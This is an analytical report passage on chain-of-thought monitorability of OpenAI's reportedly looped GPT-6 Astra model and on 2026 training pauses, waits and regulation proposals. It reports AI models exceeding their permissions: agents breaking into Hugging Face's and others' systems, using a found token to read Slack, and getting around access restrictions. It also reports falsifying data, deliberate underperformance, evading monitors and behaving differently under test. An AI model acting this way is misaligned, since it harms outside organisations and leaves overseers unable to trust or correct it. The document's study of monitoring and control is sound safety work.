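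Kahn (2026) reports in *AI experts worry OpenAI's Astra model may be a dangerous step* that Pachocki and several colleagues said OpenAI had limited its use of looping to keep the model's reasoning legible. This nearly confirms that Astra uses looping, though the wording is Kahn's. Raschka thinks it highly likely that Astra uses some form of looping, but stresses that nobody has verified the report. He adds that a model with more ordinary layers would also fit Pachocki's description.

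The data and training section of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) does not describe the model's architecture.

| Question | Position in September 2026 |
|---|---|
| Does Astra loop its layers? | Yes, according to *The Information*'s source; OpenAI did not deny it |
| What is its serial depth? | Within a factor of two of GPT-4's, according to Pachocki; OpenAI never published GPT-4's |
| Which layers repeat, and how many times? | Undisclosed |
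| Did training use more loops than the released model does? | Undisclosed |
| Can OpenAI change the number of loops after training? | Undisclosed |

### Within a factor of two

Astral Codex Ten explains the reasoning behind Pachocki's defence. GPT-2 had 48 layers and GPT-3 had 96, and the blog's author guesses 120 for GPT-4 and 180 for Astra. Nobody complained when earlier models gained ordinary layers, although these also let a model do more computation between tokens. If looping gives Astra a depth of 180, the safety implications are about the same as for an ordinary 180-layer model, which a rival could build without telling anyone.

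Pachocki's statement allows a wide range of depths. If GPT-4 had 120 layers, "within a factor of two" would cover any depth from 60 to 240. A looped model could reach 240 by running 40 layers five times, with 20 ordinary layers before the loop and 20 after it. It could reach 200 by running 80 layers twice, with the same ordinary layers before and after. The statement therefore does not establish how many loops Astra uses or how much of the network they cover.

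GPT-4 is also an odd choice for the comparison. It dates from 2023, before OpenAI's reasoning models, and the monitorability results compare Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol. Pachocki's phrase "present frontier models" presumably includes Sol. Outsiders would have learned much more from Sol's depth. If GPT-4 has 120 layers, which is a guess, Sol could have a depth of 60 and Astra 240, a fourfold increase in one generation, or both could have a depth of 120.

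Depth may not be the best measure. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested how well Astra solved competition mathematics without writing any reasoning. Astra's time horizon, the length of problem that a model gets right half the time, was 30.9 minutes, compared with 3.6 minutes for Sol. AISI warns that Astra's figure may be too high if some of the problems were in its training data.

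An increase of almost nine times does not contradict Pachocki's number, since the horizon need not grow in proportion to depth. But it makes his number less reassuring, because a model can get much better at using each layer, and an overseer cares about what the model can work out unseen, regardless of how many layers that takes.

### Less evidence in the text

At the launch, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reported that Astra was better aligned than Sol but harder to monitor. The evidence on monitoring comes mostly from tests in which another model, the monitor, must infer how Astra carried out a task. In some of these tests, researchers add a hint to a question and check whether the monitor can detect that the hint influenced Astra's answer.

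OpenAI scores these tests with a measure that combines the share of real cases the monitor catches with the share of innocent cases it clears. In a simple version that multiplies the two, a monitor that catches 80% and clears 90% scores 0.72, while one that flags everything scores zero because it clears no innocent cases.

| What the monitor could see | Astra's result compared with Sol's |
|---|---|
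| Chain of thought only | Lower at most lengths; the gap narrows as the chain gets longer |
| Actions and final outputs only | Higher |
| Everything | Lower at most lengths |

Chain-of-thought monitorability declined mostly because Astra wrote shorter chains of thought, and sometimes none at all, which left the monitor less reasoning to examine. In several tests, the difference largely disappeared when OpenAI compared long chains of similar length. In two others it remained, because Astra's reasoning gave a plausible justification for its answer and left out what had influenced it. OpenAI attributes some of the improvement for monitors that saw only actions to flaws in the tests, so that improvement doesn't make up for the loss.

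OpenAI also measured controllability, which is how well a model can follow instructions about the form or content of its own reasoning, such as to use only lower-case letters. Low scores are good for safety, since a model that cannot shape its reasoning on request probably cannot disguise it. *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good*, which OpenAI published in March 2026, presented low controllability as reassuring. Six months later, higher scores had largely removed that reassurance. For chains of thought of 750 to 1,250 tokens, GPT-5.5 Thinking followed such instructions 1.7% of the time, GPT-5.6 Sol 16.1% and Astra 60.9%. AISI, using its own version of the test, measured 48% for Sol and 93% for Astra.

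When OpenAI told it to avoid detection, Astra succeeded more often than Sol. In one test, learning that a monitor was present was enough to make Astra harder to monitor. Monitors that saw its actions as well as its reasoning did much better and caught nearly everything in most of the sabotage tests, but they did badly at detecting deliberate underperformance. OpenAI concludes that it probably could not reliably catch Astra hiding an ability by failing a test on purpose. This affects every gate that depends on tests of dangerous abilities, because a low score would be weak evidence that the abilities are absent.

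More encouragingly, a monitor with full access always noticed when Astra worked on a secret mathematics problem OpenAI had given it during a programming task. OpenAI chose problems hard enough to need a long chain of thought. Long reasoning apparently still has to pass through readable text, as Korbak and colleagues argued in 2025. The tasks Astra can hide are mostly those it can do without much reasoning, but AISI's time horizon suggests there are now many more of them.

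AISI could usually understand Astra's raw reasoning, though it found the style more compressed than Sol's and some phrases unclear. Outsiders normally get only summaries of the reasoning, and up to 80% of the summaries were missing on long simulated cyber operations.

### Fewer flags for misconduct

The main evidence for better alignment is a simulation based on 54,218 tasks that OpenAI's employees had given to Codex, the company's coding agent.

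1. Researchers kept each conversation up to its last turn.
2. Astra and Sol each produced a new last turn.
3. Another model imitated the responses of the software tools, and could run code in a reconstructed workspace.
4. A monitor graded the result from 0 to 4 for misaligned behaviour.

Level 3 covers behaviour that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting data from cloud storage without asking. Astra received 34 flags at this level (0.063% of tasks), compared with 73 for Sol (0.135%). Neither model received a flag at level 4, which covers behaviour that is part of a broader misaligned plan. Less serious flags were also rarer for Astra, at 13.62% of tasks compared with 19.46% for Sol. In one of Astra's more serious cases, a user had asked it to investigate duplicate notifications. Astra found a secret access token in a running service and used it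 to read Slack messages without asking permission.

The decline in monitorability may have affected this evidence, because OpenAI judged misalignment in the simulation by reading the models' chains of thought. If Astra writes down less of its reasoning, it could be flagged less often for the same behaviour. To explain the whole difference, the share of misconduct that the monitor caught would have to be less than half as large for Astra as for Sol (34/73 = 47%). That seems a large gap for a monitor that examined whole turns, but OpenAI does not report how many cases the monitor missed for each model.

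Astra's reasoning also showed awareness of a possible test more often than Sol's, in 9.6% of the simulated tasks compared with 2.8%. Excluding every task in which either model mentioned a possible test slightly widened the gap, to 57% fewer serious flags for Astra. This cannot exclude tasks in which a model suspected a test but did not write it down.

Other tests measure what a model does, so a less informative chain of thought cannot explain their results. In simulated offices with email, messaging and sales software, Astra caused a misaligned outcome in 3.4% of runs and Sol in 18.8%. When a warning or an access restriction blocked a task, Astra looked for a way around it in 19% of runs and Sol in 64%. Astra therefore probably does behave better than Sol in situations like these.

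Outside evaluators were more cautious. AISI tested Astra in simulations of difficult security exercises. It attacked systems outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs when the rules did not mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they excluded internet access more explicitly. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs of one task, compared with 36 of 100 for Sol. But in at least 41% of Apollo's samples at the two settings reported, Astra mentioned that it might be in a test. Apollo had only three days for testing and concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment either way.

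OpenAI decided to release Astra despite the decline because the model's alignment results made the company "confident in still deploying this model to the wider public". OpenAI regards good alignment as the main protection and monitoring as an extra layer. It also extended its monitoring for misaligned behaviour to every customer's use of Astra with tools. The decision is easier to defend for dangers that monitors can see in a model's actions, such as destroying data. The chain of thought matters most for detecting deliberate underperformance on tests, so there OpenAI was relying on good behaviour that had become harder to check.

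### Capability or architecture

OpenAI's researchers denied that architecture caused the decline. Tomek Korbak, lead author of the 2025 advice, attributed it to the models' greater intelligence, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says Humans Need to Be Able to Monitor How AI ‘Thinks.’* OpenAI's claim in the system card is narrower. The company is "quite confident" that architectural changes did not cause the rise in controllability. In Astra, that rise occurred especially during reinforcement learning. OpenAI does not express the same confidence about the shorter chains of thought or the ability to solve problems without them.

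Raschka also finds the link to looping weak. More capable models tend to need fewer tokens. GPT-5.6 Luna, a smaller model than Sol, uses about 80% more tokens for similar performance, and he doubts that anyone worries that Sol's lower token use makes it much harder to interpret.

Astra's greater capability is a reasonable explanation for the shorter chains, but it does not rule out looping as a cause, because looping may be part of what made Astra more capable. If Astra needs fewer words because it does more computation before each one, then the architecture and the greater capability are both causes. Raschka thinks Astra performs well mainly because of better data and training, which would make looping a small cause at most.

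OpenAI's November paper *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), which Pachocki co-wrote, examined how pretraining, architecture, reinforcement learning and model-generated data affect controllability and the ability to reason without a chain of thought. Reasoning without a chain of thought improved with better text prediction in pretraining and with "some architectural changes". Reinforcement learning and model-generated data could increase controllability. The business magazine Inc. Russia says the study covered models from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra. By its account, transparency fell because of architecture, training methods and the wish to save computation, as well as greater capability.

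The November findings fit the system card's claim about controllability. They are harder to reconcile with the broader claim that architecture was not involved, since reasoning without a chain of thought is one of the two abilities that worried AISI. However, the phrase "some architectural changes" may not refer to looping. OpenAI also calls both measures imperfect proxies for monitorability.

Raschka describes one small experiment, published in August 2026, on a related design. In that design, a model's final vector for each token feeds into the computation of the next token, somewhat as in Coconut. A model with 1 billion parameters using this design wrote shorter reasoning on a mathematics test without losing accuracy, but the effect disappeared after further training to follow instructions. Astra's reported loop works within each token, so the result may not apply to it.

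A developer could settle the question by training several models (say, three) on the same data with the same reinforcement learning, varying only the layers.

| Model | Stored layers | Passes through them | Serial depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shallow | 60 | 1 | 60 |
| Looped | 60 | 2 | 120 |
| Deep | 120 | 1 | 120 |

Researchers would then measure what each model can do without writing out its reasoning, how often a monitor catches its misconduct, and how well it controls its chain of thought. If the looped and deep models were equally hard to monitor, and both harder than the shallow one, depth would be the cause and looping would only be a more efficient way to get it. If the looped model were harder to monitor than the deep one, looping itself would be contributing to the difficulty.

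The shallow model would probably be less capable than the other two, so to test OpenAI's explanation, the developer could also train it for longer, until it matched the looped model on ordinary tests. If the two were then equally easy to monitor at each length of reasoning, greater capability would be enough to explain the decline.

Running Astra with fewer loops would take less compute but be much less informative. A looped model can learn to depend on the repetitions, as Huginn did, so removing some could impair it, and an impaired model might be easier to monitor for reasons unrelated to looping. Outside researchers could train small versions of the three models, although MiniMax's experience with attention shows that a difference can appear only in larger models. OpenAI is better placed to train them at a useful scale. It may already have made similar comparisons, but the system card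 does not give the evidence behind OpenAI's confidence.

### The fear of a precedent

Some critics worried more about what might follow Astra than about Astra itself. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the research organisation Redwood Research, wrote that the news, if true, "may be the single worst development for AI security/safety to date". He had led an outside investigation of the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems. According to Gizmodo, he said the lack of chains of thought would have greatly undermined his team's work.

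Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, wrote that if the report was accurate, the company seemed to be violating "one of the few redlines that exists in the AI industry". This overstates how firm the 2025 advice was, since it did not forbid looping or set a maximum depth.

OpenAI followed much of that advice. It tested monitorability at length, published unfavourable results, and explained why it released the model anyway. It did not explain its choice of architecture in the system card, but it can answer that, under the advice, it needed to do so only if people could not monitor the model. Adler's red line was at most a shared expectation, and Hashim reports that some people thought no company should take even a small step that weakened monitoring in order to improve performance.

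Pachocki's reply did not fully reassure Greenblatt, partly because OpenAI could raise the number of loops later. A developer normally has to train a new model to get more depth, but may be able to deepen a looped model just by changing a setting. OpenAI could have trained Astra to work with many loops and released it with only a few. A gate before training would not catch a later increase, and outsiders might not notice it.

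Research suggests this is possible but depends on how the developer trained the model, since Huginn can use varying numbers of loops and Ouro cannot. Even when a model can, the benefit depends on the task. Raschka notes Huginn's score on a test of everyday reasoning levelled off after about eight loops, while mathematics and programming benefited from more. OpenAI could address this concern by publishing the range of loops used in Astra's training and how the model performs beyond it.

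Available computation also limits the number of loops. Astral Codex Ten points out that a developer with a fixed amount of computation can use it for more loops per token or for more tokens, and that the best balance is somewhere in between. The blog's author guesses that OpenAI settled on two to four loops. He expects a repeated layer to help less than a new one, and he thinks developers cannot yet train a model to replace its chain of thought with endless looping. A better training method could remove these practical obstacles.

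Other companies may have less reason to stop where OpenAI did. Kahn found that several experts feared the release would make looping normal, and that rivals would then take it further until nobody could follow a model's reasoning. These experts included Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who runs the AI Futures Project, a forecasting organisation. He replied to Pachocki that the problem remained even if OpenAI went no further. Buck Shlegeris, who leads Redwood Research, also worried about a race.

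Other developers have a real but limited incentive to copy OpenAI. Raschka describes SMELT, a September 2026 study that compared looped and ordinary models with about the same parameter count, computation per token and memory use. The looped models ran the middle half of their layers twice. SMELT estimates that they needed between 6.8% and 18% less training computation to predict text equally well, which would save roughly $20 million to $54 million on a training run with $300 million of computing. The largest models in the study had 54 billion parameters, and the estimate comes from fitted curves, so the saving for frontier models could be quite different. The result also applies to two passes and is not evidence that twenty would bring the same benefit.

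Raschka's survey of looped models includes no frontier model besides Astra. His examples from other developers, Nanbeige4.2-3B and ByteDance's Ouro, are small and came out before Astra, so rivals could learn the method without OpenAI. Astra may have changed their estimate of whether it works in a leading product and whether they could tolerate the criticism. If another company adopts the method, the public may not find out, since it learned about Astra only from an anonymous source.

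Pachocki wrote that he wanted to prevent the reporting from setting off "a race into unmonitorability". Days later, in *An Alien Mind* (2026), he called for stronger safeguards and international coordination. But rivals can copy little of OpenAI's restraint unless the company says what it consists of. If OpenAI published a maximum depth, other developers could adopt the same limit and critics could hold OpenAI to it. The drawback is that OpenAI would reveal part of its design to competitors.

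### "Beyond a limit"

In the system card, OpenAI writes that it "will not accept further degradation of monitoring beyond a limit". More degradation could be acceptable, however, if the company finds new ways to show that a model's alignment extends to situations that were not in its training. OpenAI is looking into such alternatives, including methods that read a model's internal activity, and said it would share more about its approach in the following months.

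Gizmodo pointed out that OpenAI did not explain how it might define the limit. A usable definition would need at least a test, a score and a consequence. For example, OpenAI could promise not to release a model if a monitor that reads only its chain of thought catches less than 70% of the misconduct in a fixed set of tasks. OpenAI would also have to specify the amount of reasoning, because Astra does much worse with short chains of thought than with long ones, and test the model under instructions to avoid detection, because a limit based only on ordinary behaviour would not cover the largest changes.

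The exception also needs a standard, because "new ways" of demonstrating alignment could mean either a well-tested method that outsiders have confirmed or a promising experiment inside the company. If OpenAI decides when a replacement is good enough, it can exceed the limit whenever it is satisfied with its own work.

The next model soon tested the promise. On 17 November 2026 OpenAI published its *GPT-6.2 System Card*, which covers GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the blogger Zvi quotes the card's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra is better than GPT-6 Astra at evading chain-of-thought monitoring in some tests. GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs of detecting when it was being tested. Monitors that see both reasoning and actions can still catch particular attempts at sabotage or escape, but Zvi thinks OpenAI has no apparent plan to reverse the trend.

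OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra anyway. It may have judged the further decline small enough, or considered its other evidence of alignment sufficient. The September promise contains no figure that outsiders could use to check either judgement. OpenAI expects the pressure to continue, because it concluded in its November study that models will become harder to monitor through their chains of thought as they become more intelligent.

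## Checks before training and internal use in 2026

A company decides whether to release a model, as OpenAI did with GPT-6.2 Astra, after training it and usually after the company's own staff have begun to use it. During 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic added checks before training and before internal use. Models had broken into other organisations' computers during tests and were doing a growing share of the work of building their successors.

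### Harm during tests

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of the model-sharing site Hugging Face, although nobody had asked them to attack it. Hugging Face detected the intrusion, and about a week later OpenAI announced that its agents were responsible, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*.

Other developers then disclosed break-ins by their own models. Anthropic reviewed 141,000 test runs and reported on 30 July that Claude had got into the systems of three organisations. Meta reported a case in August. In September, after questions from the *Wall Street Journal*, Google disclosed that Gemini had got into three companies' systems during a test in May.

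Stricter release decisions would not have prevented these break-ins, because they happened in the companies' own tests. Withholding a model from the public also does not stop thieves from copying its weights. Anthropic has said that keeping a model internal does not make it safe.

### Models that help build models

The other reason for earlier gates is recursive self-improvement, in which AI models help to develop better models, which then help to develop the next ones. No company has achieved the full form, in which a model would build its successor without human involvement. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that companies must slow the growth of AI's capabilities so that work on its risks can keep up. He was worried by the Hugging Face incident and by how much AI already contributes to AI research, including at Anthropic. Financial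 Express' *We must slow the pace* reports his warning that within six to twelve months AI could be able to lead a swarm of agents that takes over the internet.

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit, examined Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. The true figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times, and METR thought that around 80% of the acceleration probably came from Anthropic's own use of AI.

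Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, the source of those two figures, also gives reasons for caution. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and METR called what it heard from staff very hard to interpret. Most of the gain came from AI assisting researchers rather than working alone. The article's author, who uses Claude for programming every day, found some of the new models worse than the old ones during the same period. A model may well improve quickly on tasks with a clear measure of success and more slowly, or not at all, on a customer's untidy code.

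Even so, a doubling makes the decision to allow internal use more important than the decision to release. If a new model speeds up research, it starts to affect the next model as soon as researchers use it. A check only before release would leave that use unreviewed, possibly for months.

### OpenAI's check before internal use

When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September, it described several measures for developing and using Astra and similar models inside the company. It isolated them more strictly and encrypted their checkpoints, the copies of the weights that developers save during training. It monitored the full record of what a model did, including its chain of thought. OpenAI also introduced an alignment evaluation that can block internal use.

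These measures deal with different dangers. Isolation limits what a model can reach if it misbehaves, while encryption makes a stolen copy useless to anyone without the key. Monitoring can catch misconduct while it is happening. Only the evaluation holds back the model, because employees cannot start using it until the evaluation is complete. If staff were already using the model during testing, the company might learn of a fault only after the model had deleted their files.

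OpenAI's safety overview gives no pass mark for the evaluation and does not name the people who review the result. A model might also pass only because it recognised that it was being tested and behaved well as a result.

A model may use real software tools during reinforcement learning, so it can do harm before its training ends. Evaluating the model after training is too late to prevent that harm.

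### OpenAI's pauses

OpenAI paused some training in August. In September it paused training and testing of its most capable models for safety and security work, according to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). The September pause followed a series of incidents, which the Turkish technology site Webtekno describes in *OpenAI, "Yapay Zekâyı Yavaşlatma" Çağrısında Anthropic'e Destek Verdi*. In one, an agent on a training task got past its internet restrictions and reached a public chatbot, which led to a leak of users' images. OpenAI's agents had also gained unauthorised access to government websites.

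Both pauses differed from the gate that stopped the SPICE balloon, because the research councils had set that gate's conditions before the flight. OpenAI stopped because something had gone wrong. It said it would resume training when it was confident that it had additional safeguards, and only OpenAI could judge whether that condition was met.

Stopping the tests as well as the training was sensible, since tests had caused much of the trouble, but a developer that stops testing a model also stops collecting evidence about whether it is safe. To resume, the developer needs some confidence in its isolation and monitoring that does not depend on the dangerous model. It could get this by having people, or a weaker model, try to break out of the isolated environment.

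OpenAI later said the September pause had put it at a serious competitive disadvantage, and used this to argue for common standards that would let a company be careful without falling behind.

### GPT-6.1 Astra and safety cases for training

On 28 September OpenAI halted the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after its own researchers raised safety concerns. The company said it had to balance the model's greater capability against its unauthorised behaviour, KTVU reports.

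A developer that shelves a release can keep the base model, the version that comes out of pretraining, and repeat the later stages of training to see whether the unwanted behaviour disappears. Those stages usually take less computation than pretraining. If the fault comes from pretraining, repeating them may only hide it. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra seven weeks after it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra.

In September OpenAI also proposed safety cases for training in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. By 30 November the company's leaders were calling on all developers to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before building more powerful systems.

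A safety case for a training run is harder to make than one for a finished model, because the model does not exist yet. The evidence has to come from smaller or earlier models and from the precautions around the run. Since small models are a poor guide to abilities they lack, a cautious reviewer would rely mainly on the precautions. The developer might have to show that the training environment could contain a model more capable than expected, that monitors would notice if the model tried to leave, and that an intruder could not copy the weights.

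Such a case would also need a rule for stopping a training run partway. During the run, the developer can test each checkpoint and compare the results with the forecast used to approve it. If a checkpoint can do something the forecast ruled out, the original argument no longer holds, and the run should stop until someone has made a new argument.

### Anthropic drops its pledge

Anthropic once made a firmer commitment than OpenAI's pauses. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards that more capable models require, included a pledge to pause development if those safeguards were inadequate. In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy and dropped the pledge. Under the new version, it would not pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

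Futurism quotes Anthropic's argument that if one developer paused while others continued without strong protections, this "could result in a world that is less safe", because the least careful companies would set the pace. No strong law bound Anthropic's competitors to the same rules, and a company that fell behind would do its safety research on outdated models.

This is a serious argument for a company that really is more careful than its rivals, but every company can believe that about itself, and if they all reason this way, none will ever pause. The change also removed a possible model for legislation, since lawmakers find it easier to require what a leading company already does.

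In June Anthropic said it would slow down if every rival did the same. Tech Trenches called this a pledge Anthropic would never have to keep, because at least one rival would always refuse.

### Pretraining moves to January

On 30 November Anthropic announced that it had moved pretraining of its next frontier model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks that did not depend on its rivals. Smaller pretraining experiments continue in the meantime. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei still rejects a general pause as infeasible and undesirable. He does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first, and he believes that companies can build it safely if they slow down enough, which is why Anthropic delayed the training.

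In *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026), Amodei says he could extend the delay "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January". Global News' *Anthropic looks to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving itself, CEO says* quotes his statement that no incident, or credible suspicion of one, prompted the decision. This is an important difference from OpenAI's September pause. The model Anthropic held back did not exist yet.

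Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, lists what Anthropic is doing with the time:

- It has set up highly restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models and plans to move more research into similar environments.
- It has found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, and is replacing some outside software with its own.
- It has moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and is moving more than 100 others.
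- It is improving its pretraining data and the tasks it uses for reinforcement learning, in order to make the model better aligned.
- It assesses significant algorithmic advances for safety and monitorability before using them in training.

The assessment of algorithmic advances is the closest Anthropic comes to a gate for untested designs. It matches the advice of Korbak and colleagues, and it comes before the training run, when the design is much easier to change. If Anthropic applied the assessment to recurrent depth, for instance, it could compare small looped and ordinary models before choosing one for a full-size run. But Mathur reports no threshold, so a new method might go ahead even if it made the model somewhat harder to monitor.

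Anthropic also requires a risk assessment, signed by its Responsible Scaling Officer, before it trains a more powerful model, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). Having a named official sign makes it clear who is responsible for a bad decision, but the officer works for Anthropic and no outsider has to sign.

The restraint extends to finished models. Anthropic has delayed the full internal deployment of one frontier model, Global News reports. The company has also paused the general release of new frontier models until it is better at detecting misuse. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* quotes Amodei calling these "costly delays". Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5.2 three weeks earlier.

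### The 14-day wait

Amodei also announced an experiment in which Anthropic will wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it in research on making future models more capable. Research on alignment, security and safety is exempt, and the company may lengthen the wait. Amodei wants a law that would require all frontier developers to wait longer, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, and would let a qualified agency extend this substantially. He compares the wait to a control rod, which keeps the chain reaction in a nuclear reactor under control.

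Suppose a developer finishes training a model on 1 March 2027. The table gives the earliest date for each kind of work.

| Work | 14-day wait | 60-day wait | 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety research with the new model | 1 March | 1 March | 1 March |
| Capabilities research with older models | No delay | No delay | No delay |
| Capabilities research with the new model | 15 March | 30 April | 30 May |

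The wait would not by itself postpone a release, and it would not stop the developer from planning or even training another model with older tools. It would take away only the extra help that the new model could have given. How much time this costs depends on how good that help is. If research goes s times as fast with the new model as with the older ones, and the wait lasts w days, the older models do w days of work that the new one could have done in w/s days. So the wait sets research back by

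delay = w × (1 − 1/s)

| Speed of research with the new model | 14-day wait | 60-day wait | 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 times as fast | 2.3 days | 10 days | 15 days |
| 2 times as fast | 7 days | 30 days | 45 days |
| 10 times as fast | 12.6 days | 54 days | 81 days |

These speeds are invented, and real research does not speed up so evenly. Still, the calculation supports Amodei's comparison with a control rod in one respect. A fixed wait delays research only a little while models are modest assistants, and delays it more as they take over the work. But the delay can never be longer than the wait. If a model ever sped up research a hundredfold, each day after the 14-day wait would bring as much progress as three months had before.

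The exemption makes sense because the purpose of waiting is to study the new model, which may require using it. But some research could improve both safety and capabilities. For example, a better method of finding mistakes in a model's reasoning could make that model safer and the next one more capable. Anthropic currently decides whether a project falls under the exemption, although Amodei suggests that an outside evaluator could do it.

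### Amodei's proposals for law

Amodei wants Congress to require steps like these. Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a hostile commentary, describes the start of his plan in some detail, and the news reports cover the rest.

| Principle | What it would require |
|---|---|
| Risk assessment | An assessment of alignment, monitoring and security risks before training or internal deployment of a new frontier model; public disclosure of serious incidents |
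| Testing and auditing | Tests by government agencies or organisations they license, covering biology, cybersecurity, loss of control and other risks to national security |
| Embedded evaluators | Outsiders inside each company, with access like an employee's, who judge its safety practices |
| Speed limit | The wait of 60 to 90 days |
| Pacing | A ban on training or deploying models above certain levels of capability unless safety and security have improved to match |

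Testing and auditing would add the most to what companies do voluntarily. If a model's risk were unacceptable, the government could use a defined administrative process to block internal training and deployment as well as commercial release, even if the company wanted to continue. Developers could show sensitive evidence to evaluators or regulators in private instead of publishing it.

Amodei also wants the federal law to be a minimum that the states can exceed, and he opposes any weakening of companies' liability for harm. A company that fulfilled every duty in the law could still be liable if it failed to take reasonable care. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) strongly agrees on both points in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, although he thinks what Anthropic regards as responsible practice is still woefully inadequate.

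Anthropic's lobbying has been less ambitious. In October *Politico* reported on a draft bill that the company had been promoting in Congress. According to Tech Trenches, only the Department of Commerce could ask for a model to be stopped under the draft, and it would have to persuade a federal judge that there was an imminent risk of more than a billion dollars in damage, or of more than 50 people dead or seriously injured. The draft would also have overridden some state rules. An Anthropic policy lead soon said that the company would revise that part, and the November essay suggests the opposite approach. Congress could therefore pass a law that has Anthropic's support but contains little of what Amodei proposed in public.

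### Companies as their own judges

Critics of every kind object that Anthropic sets the conditions for its delay and decides when it has met them. Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside the company saw the original November date or will see the day pretraining begins. The essay does not provide for anyone to check the 14-day wait or publish a record of which projects used the new model.

There is some evidence that the delay is real. On 26 October, before it sold shares to the public, Anthropic stated in its prospectus that it had recently postponed pretraining a frontier model for more than a month to protect the weights from theft. A false statement there could have led to legal trouble, so even Tech Trenches believes that something was postponed. The prospectus is weaker evidence of the quality of the work done during the delay. For instance, a count of 18,000 repaired security issues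 does little to show how many remain or how serious the repaired ones were.

The political scientist Dave Karpf had made a broader version of this objection in September, in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026). He agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes the dangers worse, so he does not want the industry to regulate itself. He adds that Anthropic was winning the race it proposed to slow down. Amodei accepts much of this, at least in principle. He argues for a law because, he writes, nobody should trust large technology companies' self-regulation as a complete solution.

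Embedded evaluators could narrow the gap if they had the right to see the schedule, the records of each model's use and the officer's risk assessment. Their independence would then matter a great deal. Hot Air claims that Anthropic, its investors and people close to its founders have funded or have personal ties to much of the AI safety field, and that the auditors would therefore be friends of the company. It presents this as a scheme to control the whole industry, which goes well beyond its evidence. Even so, rules on evaluators' funding and conflicts of interest would add little burden, and the patent dispute in the SPICE project shows how much trouble an undeclared interest can cause.

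A government agency would be more independent but could still make mistakes. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded a video company, complains in Freedom Bunker that Amodei writes at length about aligning AI but never about aligning the officials who could switch it off. A defined administrative process and a right of appeal would partly address this complaint but would slow the agency in an emergency.

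### Whether 14 days is enough

The mathematician Olle Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds the 14-day wait almost too small to discuss. He imagines that self-improving AI takes six generations to escape human control. Even if all progress stopped during each wait, six 14-day waits would gain Anthropic 84 days. He considers six generations optimistic. The real gain would also be smaller because research with older models continues during the waits. If each new model doubled the speed of research, for example, the six waits would gain only 42 days.

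By the same generous calculation, waits of 60 to 90 days would gain 360 to 540 days. Häggström objects that Amodei recommends these longer waits but will not adopt them without a guarantee that OpenAI and other competitors will do the same. He thinks a company that may be on course to destroy the world should take any chance to delay that outcome, whatever its rivals do. He is among the critics who want Anthropic and OpenAI to stop unilaterally and tell the world why.

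The natural reply is Anthropic's February argument that if it stopped alone, less careful companies would lead. The strength of that argument depends on the length of the delay. Amodei calls six weeks very substantial, because leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic led by three months, a six-week delay would lose it almost half the lead. If it stopped completely, it would lose the whole lead and most of its influence over other companies, though a public warning from the developer of a leading model might change what governments do.

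Apollo Research had only three days to test GPT-6 Astra, so a 14-day wait would be an improvement for a simple outside evaluation. METR's review of Anthropic took 78 days, from 12 August to 29 October, which gives some idea of how long a careful investigation takes, although it covered a company and not just a model. To see how a new model behaves over weeks of real work, an evaluator would need something closer to the 60 to 90 days that Amodei recommends.

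For that reason, it is better to treat the 14-day wait as a trial of the procedure. Anthropic can find out whether staff obey it, which projects are hard to classify as safety or capabilities work, and how much the company loses by waiting. The trial would be more useful if Anthropic published the results.

### The advantage to established companies

David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's council of science advisers, calls Amodei's campaign regulatory capture, meaning that a company shapes rules to keep out competitors. In *다리오 아모데이의 AI 속도조절론, 속내는 경쟁자 죽이기?*, the South Korean news site OhmyNews reports his evidence, a claim that Anthropic's lobbyists want the law to cover any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations. Training a current frontier model takes about 10²⁷, a hundred times as many. A small company that adapted a freely available model above the threshold might then have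 to meet the same requirements as Anthropic.

If Sacks describes the bill correctly, this is a good objection to the threshold, but a weaker one to Amodei's principles, since Congress could choose a higher number. Any threshold based on computation will be imperfect, because better methods let developers build capable models with less computation. A limit based on tested abilities would match the danger more closely, but a company could not know before training whether the limit would apply.

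Mandatory tests and resident evaluators would also weigh more heavily on small companies, because they cost roughly the same whatever a company's size. The waiting period would weigh more on the leader if it applied only to models significantly more capable than existing ones, since the leader would have to wait after every advance and a newcomer still catching up would not. Anthropic would therefore bear much of the burden of its own waiting-period rule while it stayed in the lead.

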